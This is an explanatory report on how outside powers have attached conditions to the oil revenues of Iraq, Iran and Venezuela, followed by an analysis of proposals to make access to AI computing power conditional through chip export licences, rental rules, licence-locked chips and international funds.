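The United States can pressure Iraq because Iraq keeps its oil money in New York. Iran kept most of its oil money elsewhere, mainly in the Asian countries that bought the oil. From 2013, Congress still controlled where Iran could hold that money and what it could buy with it, by threatening the banks that received the payments. This did not require a UN account, a contract committee or Iran's consent.

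### Making buyers' banks hold the money

A foreign bank usually needs an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account, to handle dollar payments. In December 2011 President Barack Obama signed a defence law under which foreign banks could lose these accounts if they did significant business with the Central Bank of Iran. Most payments for Iranian oil went to that central bank, so a bank that handled them risked losing its correspondent accounts.

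The State Department could exempt a country's banks if the country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian crude. David Cohen, the US Treasury official in charge of sanctions, told a Senate committee that Congress wanted large but gradual cuts because a sudden loss of Iranian oil could have raised the world price and benefited Iran (Cohen 2013, *Iran Sanctions*).

A second law, signed in August 2012, restricted the money from the sales that continued. From 6 February 2013, its section 504 added two requirements to the exemption. *What does section 504 of the TRA do?* (2013), from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), explains them. The exemption now covered only trade between Iran and the buyer's own country. The buyer also had to pay into an account in that country, and Iran could not bring the money home.

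If a Japanese refinery bought $100 million of Iranian oil, for example, the money would stay in a bank in Japan. Iran could use it to buy Japanese goods that no other sanction banned, but not to pay a German engineering firm. If Iran wanted only $40 million of goods from Japan, the other $60 million would remain in the bank. Food, medicine and medical devices were exempt, so Iran could also use the money to buy those from other countries.

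The rule also stopped Iran from pooling its balances. OFAC's *Do the section 504 modifications of the TRA restrict any other dealings* (2013) states that a bank risks sanctions if it finances a third country's purchase of Iranian oil, even when that country has its own exemption. US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Sanctions Against Iran*, the press release for the new rule, described the effect as "locking up" the revenue overseas.

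Section 504 had no distribution plan, no overseers and no inspectors at the border. Iran decided what to order, within the limits of the other sanctions. Governments that held the money had a commercial reason to follow the rule, because Iran could spend it only with their own exporters, except on humanitarian goods. Iran also could no longer spend its oil money wherever it liked, as Iraq had done to reward friendly countries.

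Washington rarely had to carry out this kind of threat. A 2010 law had already let the Treasury cut off foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. By June 2013, according to Cohen, the Treasury had used that power against only two banks, China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. It lifted the sanction on Elaf in May 2013, after Elaf froze an Iranian bank's accounts.

Cohen told the senators that Iran's crude exports had fallen by more than a million barrels a day, or about half, between the first law and early 2013. The lost sales were costing Iran $3 billion to $5 billion a month, and its economy had shrunk by 5 to 8 per cent in 2012. But almost all of this happened before section 504 took effect, and the European Union had banned Iranian oil in mid-2012, so his figures measure the damage from selling less oil, not from losing control of the proceeds.

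The size of the restricted balances is better evidence of the lock-up's effect. In January 2014 the White House put Iran's blocked or restricted foreign currency at about $100 billion, far more than the $64.2 billion Iraq earned in six years of Oil-for-Food sales. The holders of Iran's money could now offer to return some of it.

### Payment for nuclear steps

On 24 November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran would freeze most of its nuclear programme for six months in return for some sanctions relief, while the parties negotiated a permanent deal.

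The most urgent problem was Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that nuclear weapons use. Power reactors typically need less than 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent. But reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material, according to *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (Kerr and Katzman, 2018), a report for Congress. Iran agreed to stop making this material, dilute half of the stock it held as gas, and convert the other half to an oxide, which cannot be enriched further in that form.

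The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had sole responsibility for checking all this. In exchange, Iran would get access to $4.2 billion of its own money. USIP's *White House* (2014), a copy of the American government's statement kept by the United States Institute of Peace, gives the dates:

| Date in 2014 | $ million | What the IAEA had to confirm |
|---|---:|---|
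| 1 February | 550 | General compliance |
| 1 March | 450 | Iran has done half of the promised dilution |
| 7 March | 550 | General compliance |
| 10 April | 550 | General compliance |
| 15 April | 450 | Iran has finished the dilution |
| 14 May | 550 | General compliance |
| 17 June | 550 | General compliance |
| 20 July | 550 | Iran has met all its commitments |
| **Total** | **4,200** | |

Under this timetable, neither side had to trust the other with much at once. If the IAEA had reported at the end of February that Iran was not diluting its uranium, the six powers would have released only $550 million by then. Iran took a somewhat larger risk later, because when it finished diluting in April, it had given up its most valuable bargaining material and still had $1.65 billion to collect.

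The IAEA's findings on uranium determined the payments to Iran, whereas Iraq's record on weapons had not affected any single payment from the UN account. The American statement listed no goods that Iran had to buy with the money, and Iran could bring it home, which Iraq never could. The six powers used the money to gain influence over Iran's nuclear programme, but gave up any say over how Iran used it.

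Iran did what it had promised. The Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control agreements, checked each promise against the IAEA's reports and marked every one as kept. Inspectors found that Iran had stopped enriching to 20 per cent by the first day. On 3 March Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, confirmed that Iran had finished half the dilution on time, and the agency's April report confirmed the rest. Inspectors also gained daily access to the enrichment plants at Fordow, which they had visited weekly, and Natanz, which they had visited every two weeks. In November 2014 Iran had 7,400 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 5 per cent, slightly less than in January.

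The six powers released all eight payments, the first from Japan. Abbas Araqchi, an Iranian negotiator, said that it had arrived in a Swiss bank account "in accordance with the agreement", as The Jordan Times reported, although he gave the amount as $500 million. The Arms Control Association notes reports of difficulty in transferring parts of the first five payments to Iranian banks, and it could not tell how much was still stuck. Banks that had spent two years learning to avoid Iranian business probably did not want to handle it again because of a six-month agreement, so US permission for a payment did not guarantee that a bank would make it.

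The powers also suspended sanctions on Iran's trade in petrochemicals, car parts and precious metals, and the United States licensed Boeing to sell spare parts for civilian aircraft. Iran could not use its restricted balances to buy gold, presumably because it could have carried the gold home and sold it for cash.

When the six months ended without a permanent deal, the parties extended the arrangement for four more. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), a US government summary, gives the new terms. Iran could draw another $2.8 billion, the same $700 million a month as before. It would turn 25 kilograms of its 20 per cent enriched uranium oxide into reactor fuel, which would make any attempt to use the material in a bomb slower and easier to detect. It would also convert about three tonnes of barely enriched uranium back to natural uranium.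 A second extension continued the monthly payments until the end of June 2015, by which time Iran had gained access to about $12 billion.

The American government estimated that oil sanctions would cost Iran $15 billion during the four-month extension, more than five times what it would receive from these payments. In July 2015 a staff memo for the House Financial Services Committee (2015) put Iran's hard currency abroad at about $150 billion. Banks complying with the sanctions reportedly held about three-quarters of this money and refused to transfer it.

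So Iran probably did not keep its promises mainly for the instalments, because it had much more to gain from the permanent deal. The instalments also let each government see whether the other would do what it had said. How far the sanctions led Iran to negotiate is also debatable. Cohen pointed out that at talks in Kazakhstan in 2013 the Iranians had asked for sanctions relief in exchange for nuclear concessions. Kerr and Katzman date the breakthrough to the election of President Hassan Rouhani that June. Both can be right, but Iran's oil income had been under pressure for well over a year before the new president agreed to a deal.

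### The permanent deal and the American exit

The permanent deal followed on 14 July 2015. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA certified that Iran had completed the required nuclear steps, and the United States, the EU and the UN stopped applying most of their sanctions that day. American intelligence officials estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

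President Donald Trump's officials argued that the relief gave Tehran more to spend on "malign activities" in the region and that the deal did not cover its ballistic missiles. The first point is true of any arrangement that releases money in return for one kind of good behaviour. Nuclear inspectors could verify how Iran treated its uranium, but Iran had not agreed to let anyone supervise its budget.

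Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, although officials in both his and Obama's administrations had certified that Iran was complying. In November his administration gave eight countries 180-day exemptions that let them keep buying Iranian oil. In April 2019 it announced that it would not renew them when they expired on 2 May (Katzman 2019). Iran began to reduce its own compliance in mid-2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2022).

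The 2014 instalments worked because each side could check the other's last step before taking its next one. The 2015 deal gave Iran much more relief, but an American president could withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the steps Iran had taken. When one did, Iran again lost access to payments for oil it had already delivered.

### The money in South Korea and Qatar

In September 2023, about $6 billion of that money moved from South Korea to accounts in Qatar as part of an agreement in which Iran and the United States each freed five prisoners. Iran could use it only for food, medicine and other humanitarian purchases. The arrangement combined a limit on spending, like the one in Iraq's account, with a political exchange, like the one in the interim nuclear deal.

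The arrangement lasted less than a month. After Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, American and Qatari officials agreed to hold the money back. American officials said Iran had not spent any of it. President Joe Biden's government had strong domestic reasons to stop the payments, but Iran had already released the prisoners, and the bargain had not made the money depend on what Hamas did. Any state considering giving up something valuable for access to an account in a third country can now point to this case.

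By 2026 Iran's frozen money lay in at least nine countries. The Wall Street Journal's estimates, which appear in Ynetnews' *Iran eyes billions in frozen assets*, are as follows:

| Where | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| China | 20–50 |
| Iraq | 15 |
| India | 7 |
| South Korea (before most of it moved to Qatar) | 7 |
| Qatar | 6 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United States | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 2 |
| Oman | 1 |

Excluding South Korea, to avoid counting the money in Qatar twice, these balances add up to between $56 billion and $86 billion. Tehran puts the total at $100 billion or more, while other experts think it is far lower. The money is spread over so many banks that nobody has a single statement like the one the UN sent the 661 Committee every week.

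### The 2026 war and the offers to release money

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian attacks and threats then stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. To bring down the oil price, the US Treasury temporarily licensed sales of Iranian oil, as it had done for Russian oil already loaded on tankers.

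An Atlantic Council article in April cited a Bloomberg estimate that Iran could be earning $139 million a day. At that rate it would take in about $4.2 billion in a month, the amount the interim deal released over six months in return for nuclear steps. The article proposed that if the Treasury extended the licence, it should bring back escrow accounts in the importing countries and let Iran spend the money only on humanitarian goods. That would be stricter than the 2013 rule, which also let Iran buy ordinary goods from the country that bought its oil.

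The article's forecast suggests that such a rule might cover few of Iran's oil sales. It predicted that most Iranian oil would keep going to China, which Iran had long supplied through tankers and payment channels designed to avoid sanctions, with India as a possible second market. Escrow accounts might have worked for Indian refiners, some of whom had shown interest in buying. But legal buyers were cautious because a temporary waiver could lapse or fail in court and leave them exposed.

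In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum of understanding, which Vice President JD Vance said was about a page and a half long. A leaked text, which nobody has independently verified, called for shipping through the strait to return to its pre-war level within 30 days. Under its terms, the United States would make frozen funds available as talks on a final agreement advanced, and the two sides would settle the procedures and the nuclear questions in 60 days of negotiations.

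Treasury issued a new oil licence, General License X, which also covered the payments. The analyst Meizlish, quoted in Iran International's *Iranian-Americans urge Trump, Vance to stop negotiating with Tehran*, said the licence appeared to contain no escrow or reporting requirement and called it "unconditioned, unrestricted sanctions relief". The frozen balances, which were supposed to wait for further negotiation, were therefore under tighter control than the new income.

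The American idea was for Iran to spend the frozen money on humanitarian goods, including American farm products. Mohamad Machine-Chian, an economist, told the same outlet that there was no way to make sure the goods reached ordinary Iranians. In Iraq, the UN had its own staff to check the distribution. Limiting purchases to wheat keeps the money itself out of the government's hands, but it also frees up whatever the government would otherwise have spent on wheat.

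Iranian officials soon claimed more than Washington would confirm. On 23 June they said the two governments had agreed to release $12 billion, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026). Six days later President Masoud Pezeshkian said Qatar would release the $6 billion. Naharnet's *Iran president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026) described his remark as an attempt to win public support in Iran for the interim deal.

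The memorandum collapsed within weeks over the strait, and fighting resumed in July. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the June terms and preferred economic pressure.

Qatar kept trying to arrange the release of Iranian assets in exchange for the reopening of the strait. Around the start of November it was seeking to free more than $6 billion, according to Adevărul's *Qatarul dorește să deblocheze active iraniene*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's. Under the plan, the United States would first end its blockade, lift sanctions on Iranian oil and stop obstructing the release of Iran's assets. Iran would then reopen the strait and begin nuclear talks within two days, rather than the seven it had first proposed. Yeni Şafak's *Qatari PM's talks with Trump, Vance yield 'good progress' on Iran* reported that later that month an unnamed Iranian official denied reports of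 an $8 billion exchange and said Tehran would negotiate only on the basis of its own seven conditions.

There was still no agreement on 1 December, when a Qatari official said mediation was continuing. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described a months-long impasse, with the US Navy blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait.

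Shortening the gap to two days reduces the time in which either side could cheat, as the small instalments of 2014 did. But shipping is harder to certify than uranium. In 2014 inspectors could weigh a stock of gas and report the amount. An American official cited by NBC said that after the June memorandum Iran launched drones towards commercial ships on several nights, and American forces shot them down. Iran has also insisted that ships follow a route it designates and coordinate with its armed forces. The two governments could look at the same traffic and disagree about whether the strait was open, and no body like the IAEA has a mandate to settle the dispute.

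### Venezuela's oil money in US Treasury accounts

In Venezuela the United States went further and took custody of the oil proceeds itself. In early January 2026 American forces raided the country and seized President Nicolás Maduro, who then faced criminal charges in an American court. On 9 January Trump signed Executive Order 14373, *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (Federal Register, 2026), which relies on the president's emergency powers under American law.

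The order applies to what it calls Foreign Government Deposit Funds. These are proceeds from Venezuelan oil, and from sales of diluent to Venezuela, that the US government holds in designated Treasury accounts. Diluent is light oil that producers mix with Venezuela's very heavy crude to make it flow. The funds cover money from sales by or to the Venezuelan government, its central bank and the state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela. According to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Prohibiting Judicial Proceedings Against Venezuelan Oil Revenues* (2026), the order treats the funds as Venezuela's sovereign property.

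Its main purpose is to keep creditors from taking the money. Venezuela has large unpaid debts, and a creditor with a court judgment could otherwise have asked an American court for the money. The order blocks every such claim, as President George W. Bush's 2003 order did for Iraq's oil money.

The order also bars anyone from transferring the money or dealing in it without US authorisation, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown concludes in *New Executive Order Shields Venezuelan Oil Revenue in US Government Custody* (2026) that this centralises control over transfers in the US government. The United States therefore controls funds that Venezuela owns, as it did with Iraq's Development Fund during the occupation.

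The occupation authority in Iraq, however, worked under a Security Council resolution, whereas the president or a successor can change an executive order without asking Caracas or the Council. The stated aim is also much broader than relief. The fact sheet describes the funds as preserved "to advance U.S. foreign policy objectives", while the order's title refers to the good of both the American and the Venezuelan people. Those aims may coincide, for example if the money pays for hospitals. If they don't, Venezuela has no list of purposes like the one in Resolution 986 to hold Washington to.

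The order's defenders have a reasonable argument for keeping creditors out of the account. HSF Kramer (2026) quotes the administration's case that guarding the funds is part of an effort to "ensure economic and political stability in Venezuela", and a new government in Caracas would gain little from oil sales if creditors took the proceeds. But that argument does not explain why the United States alone should decide on withdrawals.

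### Who holds the money, and who can sell around it

| | Iraq's account, 1996–2003 | Iran's restricted accounts, from 2013 | Iran's money in Qatar, from 2023 | Venezuela's funds, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Banks acting for the UN | Banks in each buyer's country | Banks in Qatar | US Treasury |
| What released money | Proof that goods had reached Iraq | Local or humanitarian purchases; in 2014–15, also nuclear steps | Humanitarian purchases, with American assent | American authorisation |
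| Basis | Security Council resolution and Iraq's signature | American law | Deal between the United States and Iran | Executive order |
| What kept the holder in line | UN contract and auditors | Threat of losing dollar accounts | American pressure on Qatar | The holder made the rules |

The American threat was quicker to impose than the UN account because it did not need Iran's consent, whereas Iraq had refused the account for almost five years. The threat depended on banks' need for dollars. A bank in Tokyo or Seoul with customers around the world would not risk its business for Iran. The threat was much weaker against a small bank or a middleman who could do without the American financial system.

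Iran found such people early. One was Dimitris Cambis, a Greek businessman who, according to Cohen, used Iranian government money to buy tankers and disguised the origin of the oil they carried. Iran's national tanker company renamed its ships, switched off their tracking transponders and transferred oil between vessels at sea. Babak Zanjani, an Iranian businessman, moved billions of dollars through a network that included banks in Malaysia and Tajikistan. Cohen told the senators in 2013 that the efforts to hide tankers were "not sustainable", but in 2026 Iran was still using similar methods to supply China with oil.

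Iraq had smuggled its oil mostly to its neighbours. Iran can ship oil from its own ports to its best customer, China, which is a much larger buyer and a permanent member of the Security Council. But Iran has not always been free to use the proceeds. The Wall Street Journal estimates that China holds more of Iran's frozen money than any other country.

Venezuela's arrangement covers only money that arrives in the designated accounts. If a company bought a cargo and paid for it elsewhere, the order would give the United States no hold on the payment, just as the UN had no hold on the money from the oil that Iraq sold to Syria. Control of the revenue therefore depends on who decides where the tankers go. The United States is now using force to control where Iran's tankers go, through a blockade that began over the dispute about the strait. The blockade also stops oil whose buyers would never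 have paid into a restricted account.

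## 2023–2026: proposals to make AI computing power and benefits conditional

Outsiders could attach conditions to the oil money of Iraq, Iran and Venezuela because they controlled either the oil's route to market or the banks that received the payments. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed attaching conditions to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Under many of these proposals, a state that accepted limits on dangerous AI would receive chips, computing time or a share of the income from advanced AI, and would lose them if it broke the limits. Governments already attach conditions to chips, but mainly because of military rivalry and trade.

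### Why compute could work as an incentive

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for secure chips, begins with this dependence on special hardware in massive data centres. Only a few companies design the best chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of them, including Nvidia's. A large data centre needs so much electricity, cooling and land that it is hard to hide. Suppliers can also provide compute in portions, for example by shipping 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 or renting chips out by the hour.

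AI's other ingredients are harder to take back than computing power. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can keep using it after breaking a promise. Research ideas spread through papers and through people who change jobs.

Compute gives a supplier influence only while the recipient cannot get good enough chips elsewhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states that do not lead in AI to sign an agreement. It cites *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, for the idea that leading states might also agree, to increase their share of the world market. The review also describes a harsher incentive from a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others, under which states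 that wanted certification would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

In a footnote, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two different reasons for sharing the benefits of AI. One is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share in the gains. The other is that many international agreements are deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which, roughly speaking, lets countries charge for access to their genetic resources. If people deserve a share because they bear the risk, it is hard to justify cutting them off when their government breaks a rule. If the benefits are part of a deal, they are meant to be withheld when a government doesn't keep its side.

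Proposals and current policies use four main designs:

| Design | Who holds the asset | Usual condition | How access ends | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | The chip maker, until it ships | An approved buyer and chip | The government refuses the next licence | In force |
| Rented compute | The data-centre operator | An approved customer, or a small enough amount | The operator shuts off the customer | In commercial use; new US limits |
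| Chips with renewable permission | The buyer, but someone else issues the permission | Whatever the issuer requires | The chip slows or stops | On paper for AI |
| A fund or pool | An international body | Membership or compliance | The body stops paying or serving | On paper |

### Chip exports under licence

US law requires companies to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before exporting certain advanced chips. The chip maker keeps the chips until BIS grants the licence. The government can stop the next shipment at any time, but it has no practical way to recover chips that a buyer has already installed.

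The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022. In the last days of President Joe Biden's administration, in January 2025, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. The rule put almost no restrictions on a few close allies, the tightest on states under American arms embargoes, and limits on the rest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chip companies objected, as did allies that still faced limits. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel argued that "export controls shouldn't constrain allies" and listed Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members, among the countries unhappy with the rule. In May 2025 President Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

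American policy on chip sales to China reversed twice in the meantime. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall within the American limits, and three months later it assured Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026).

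BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such applications. Now it would consider them case by case for chips up to a set performance, on conditions that Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
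- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of what the company ships to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes that the seller must also certify safeguards on remote access. Without them, a banned company could log in to an approved company's chips.

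The US government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from anywhere else. A chip going from Taiwan to Shenzhen therefore passes through the United States first, where customs can charge the tariff and a laboratory can test it.

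These conditions restrict who gets the chips and how many, and they raise money for the United States. None of them depends on what China does about AI safety, so the written terms for the next shipment would be the same whether China's government banned dangerous AI research or promoted it.

The policy has led to few chip sales. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China had also introduced import licences, so each chip needed permission from both governments. When Beijing let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, it required each company to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case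 import licenses*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, the US government would have earned about $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them, but she did not explain why. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales covered all of those chips, each would have sold for $4,000, far below the price of a chip this powerful, so either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales.

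China's refusal is the most important evidence about chips as an incentive. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that Beijing wants to depend less on American technology even though Chinese companies need more compute. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. He was probably right, and James reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate the country's market. But letting American chips back in did not reverse that dominance. After three years of restrictions and two changes of policy in 2025, Beijing had good reason to doubt that the supply would last.

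A smaller state without a chip industry has less choice. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia could each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The American think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended such partnerships that July, with safeguards to keep either state from overtaking the United States in compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS's latest rule, of November 2026, restored the formal licence requirement for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Gulf states.

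The Gulf sales come closest to using compute as a reward, because the buyers wanted the chips badly and accepted rules to get them. But the rules protect the technology from theft and diversion. In the terms the Commerce Department announced, neither government promised anything about how it would develop AI.

### Renting compute from someone else's data centre

A cloud provider keeps the chips in its own data centre, and customers send work to them over the internet and pay by the hour. The provider can end a customer's access within minutes and has no hardware to recover, so rented compute is easier to take away than exported chips.

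For years the American controls covered shipments but mostly not rentals, so Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia that they could not import (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)). On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this gap, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

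The rule measures compute by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H200s, to companies based in China or another restricted country.

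If a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, has 5,000 H200s and rents 700 to a Chinese company, the rented chips total 11.2 million TPP and the rule does not apply. To rent the company 800, or 12.8 million TPP, the operator needs an American licence. The operator cannot avoid this by splitting the 800 chips between two sites, because the rule combines data centres that share work over a network.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers chips already abroad. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs authorisation if it later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before selling. Operators that were already serving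 such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, is exempt if someone files a notice with BIS.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that BIS threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and trade blacklisting. It adds that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their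 chip imports and power use.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on operators knowing their customers. It covers Chinese companies that rent through a middleman or a subsidiary in another country, but only if somebody traces the ownership, and operators earn money from customers they have not traced. BNP had a similar reason not to question its clients in the Iraqi oil trade. Making suppliers responsible for their customers' checks helps, because a chip maker with more orders than it can fill has less to lose by refusing a doubtful one. Kress told investors that demand for Nvidia's chips was so high that the rule would not reduce total revenue, while the investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre sales next year.

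Governments also object on sovereignty grounds, since a Malaysian company operating in Malaysia needs Washington's permission to serve some customers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect national sovereignty, without naming any (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). In August Beijing had required Chinese companies to keep most of their approved H200s abroad, and three months later Washington restricted the compute they could use there. Both policies push these companies towards using Chinese chips at home.

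Rented compute could support a more generous bargain than the one in the new rule. A provider could let a state's researchers use 1,000 chips while inspectors confirmed that the state was keeping an agreement, and end access if they no longer could. BIS can grant licences case by case, so it could in principle approve rentals on these terms. But so far the United States has mostly used its power over data centres to keep China's share small.

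### Chips that need renewed permission

Researchers have proposed building the condition into the chip itself, so that a supplier could sell chips outright and still cut off their use. The buyer would own the chip and keep it at home, but the chip would work fully only with a valid digital licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists three parts:

- a licence, which the chip checks by its cryptographic signature;
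- a meter, which records use, for example in clock cycles or energy;
- a throttle, which slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out.

The chip does the checking itself, so it does not need to be online, and researchers call the method offline licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of computing operations, which a national regulator or a treaty body would renew.

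Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second and each licence covers 30 days at full speed:

*budget per chip = 10¹⁵ × 30 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations*

A data centre with 10,000 of these chips could then do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations on one set of licences. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need almost four sets, so the regulator would have three chances to stop it after it had begun. The instalments in the interim nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly.

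Shorter licences would allow a faster cut-off but make the data centre more vulnerable to disruption. With weekly licences, a dispute over paperwork could shut down a hospital's software within days. An operator could also get around a budget by leaving its chips idle for months, saving up licences and using them all at once. An expiry date on each licence would prevent this.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that a basic version could work on existing chips within a year through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip. The chips would need three fairly common security features, and public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had them. But someone with physical access to a chip could still defeat the lock, and exporting a chip gives the buyer that access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also identifies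 forged licences as a risk, and concludes that tamper-resistant hardware would be stronger but slower to develop.

A more ambitious version would have the chip check more than the amount of computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a secure system attached to AI chips that could enforce different rules as technology and agreements changed. A developer could prove that it had followed a rule without revealing how its model worked. The design is open source so that anyone could look for hidden functions.

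Openness matters because the strongest objection to these chips is about trust. A state that buys them gives a foreign body the ability to switch off its data centres. Even if the treaty allowed this only after a proven violation, the buyer would have to trust that no one had added a back door and that the licensing body would not give in to pressure from a powerful member. An open design reduces the worry about back doors, although it would be hard to verify that the chips delivered match the published design. It does nothing to protect the licensing body from pressure.

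Buyers could avoid the system by making chips without the lock. China already makes its own chips, so an agreement with the United States would cover both countries only if China built the lock into them. A smaller state might accept locked chips if it had no other source, but it would probably start looking for one.

These chips are still only proposals, at least for governing AI. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra functions on chips they already have. It shows that licensing works technically when the customer has no strong reason to break it, but a government trying to finish a secret training run would have such a reason.

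In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its purpose is to prohibit building such AI, not to reward good conduct. The institute describes the draft's numerical thresholds as guesses that need more study. It suggests leaving such details out of the treaty, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by having each country settle its inspection arrangements with the IAEA.

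### A fund or pool

An international body could collect money, models or compute and distribute them, rather than control chips. Most such proposals date from 2023 and 2024. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems with money from member states and development programmes, then supply them to groups that companies serve badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that states create a single multinational project by treaty, with a mechanism to distribute the benefits fairly among members. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, as an alternative to large corporate or national projects.

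The United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for AI in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The fund was meant to help poorer countries get compute, data and skills. Countries would not have had to accept limits on their own AI work to qualify.

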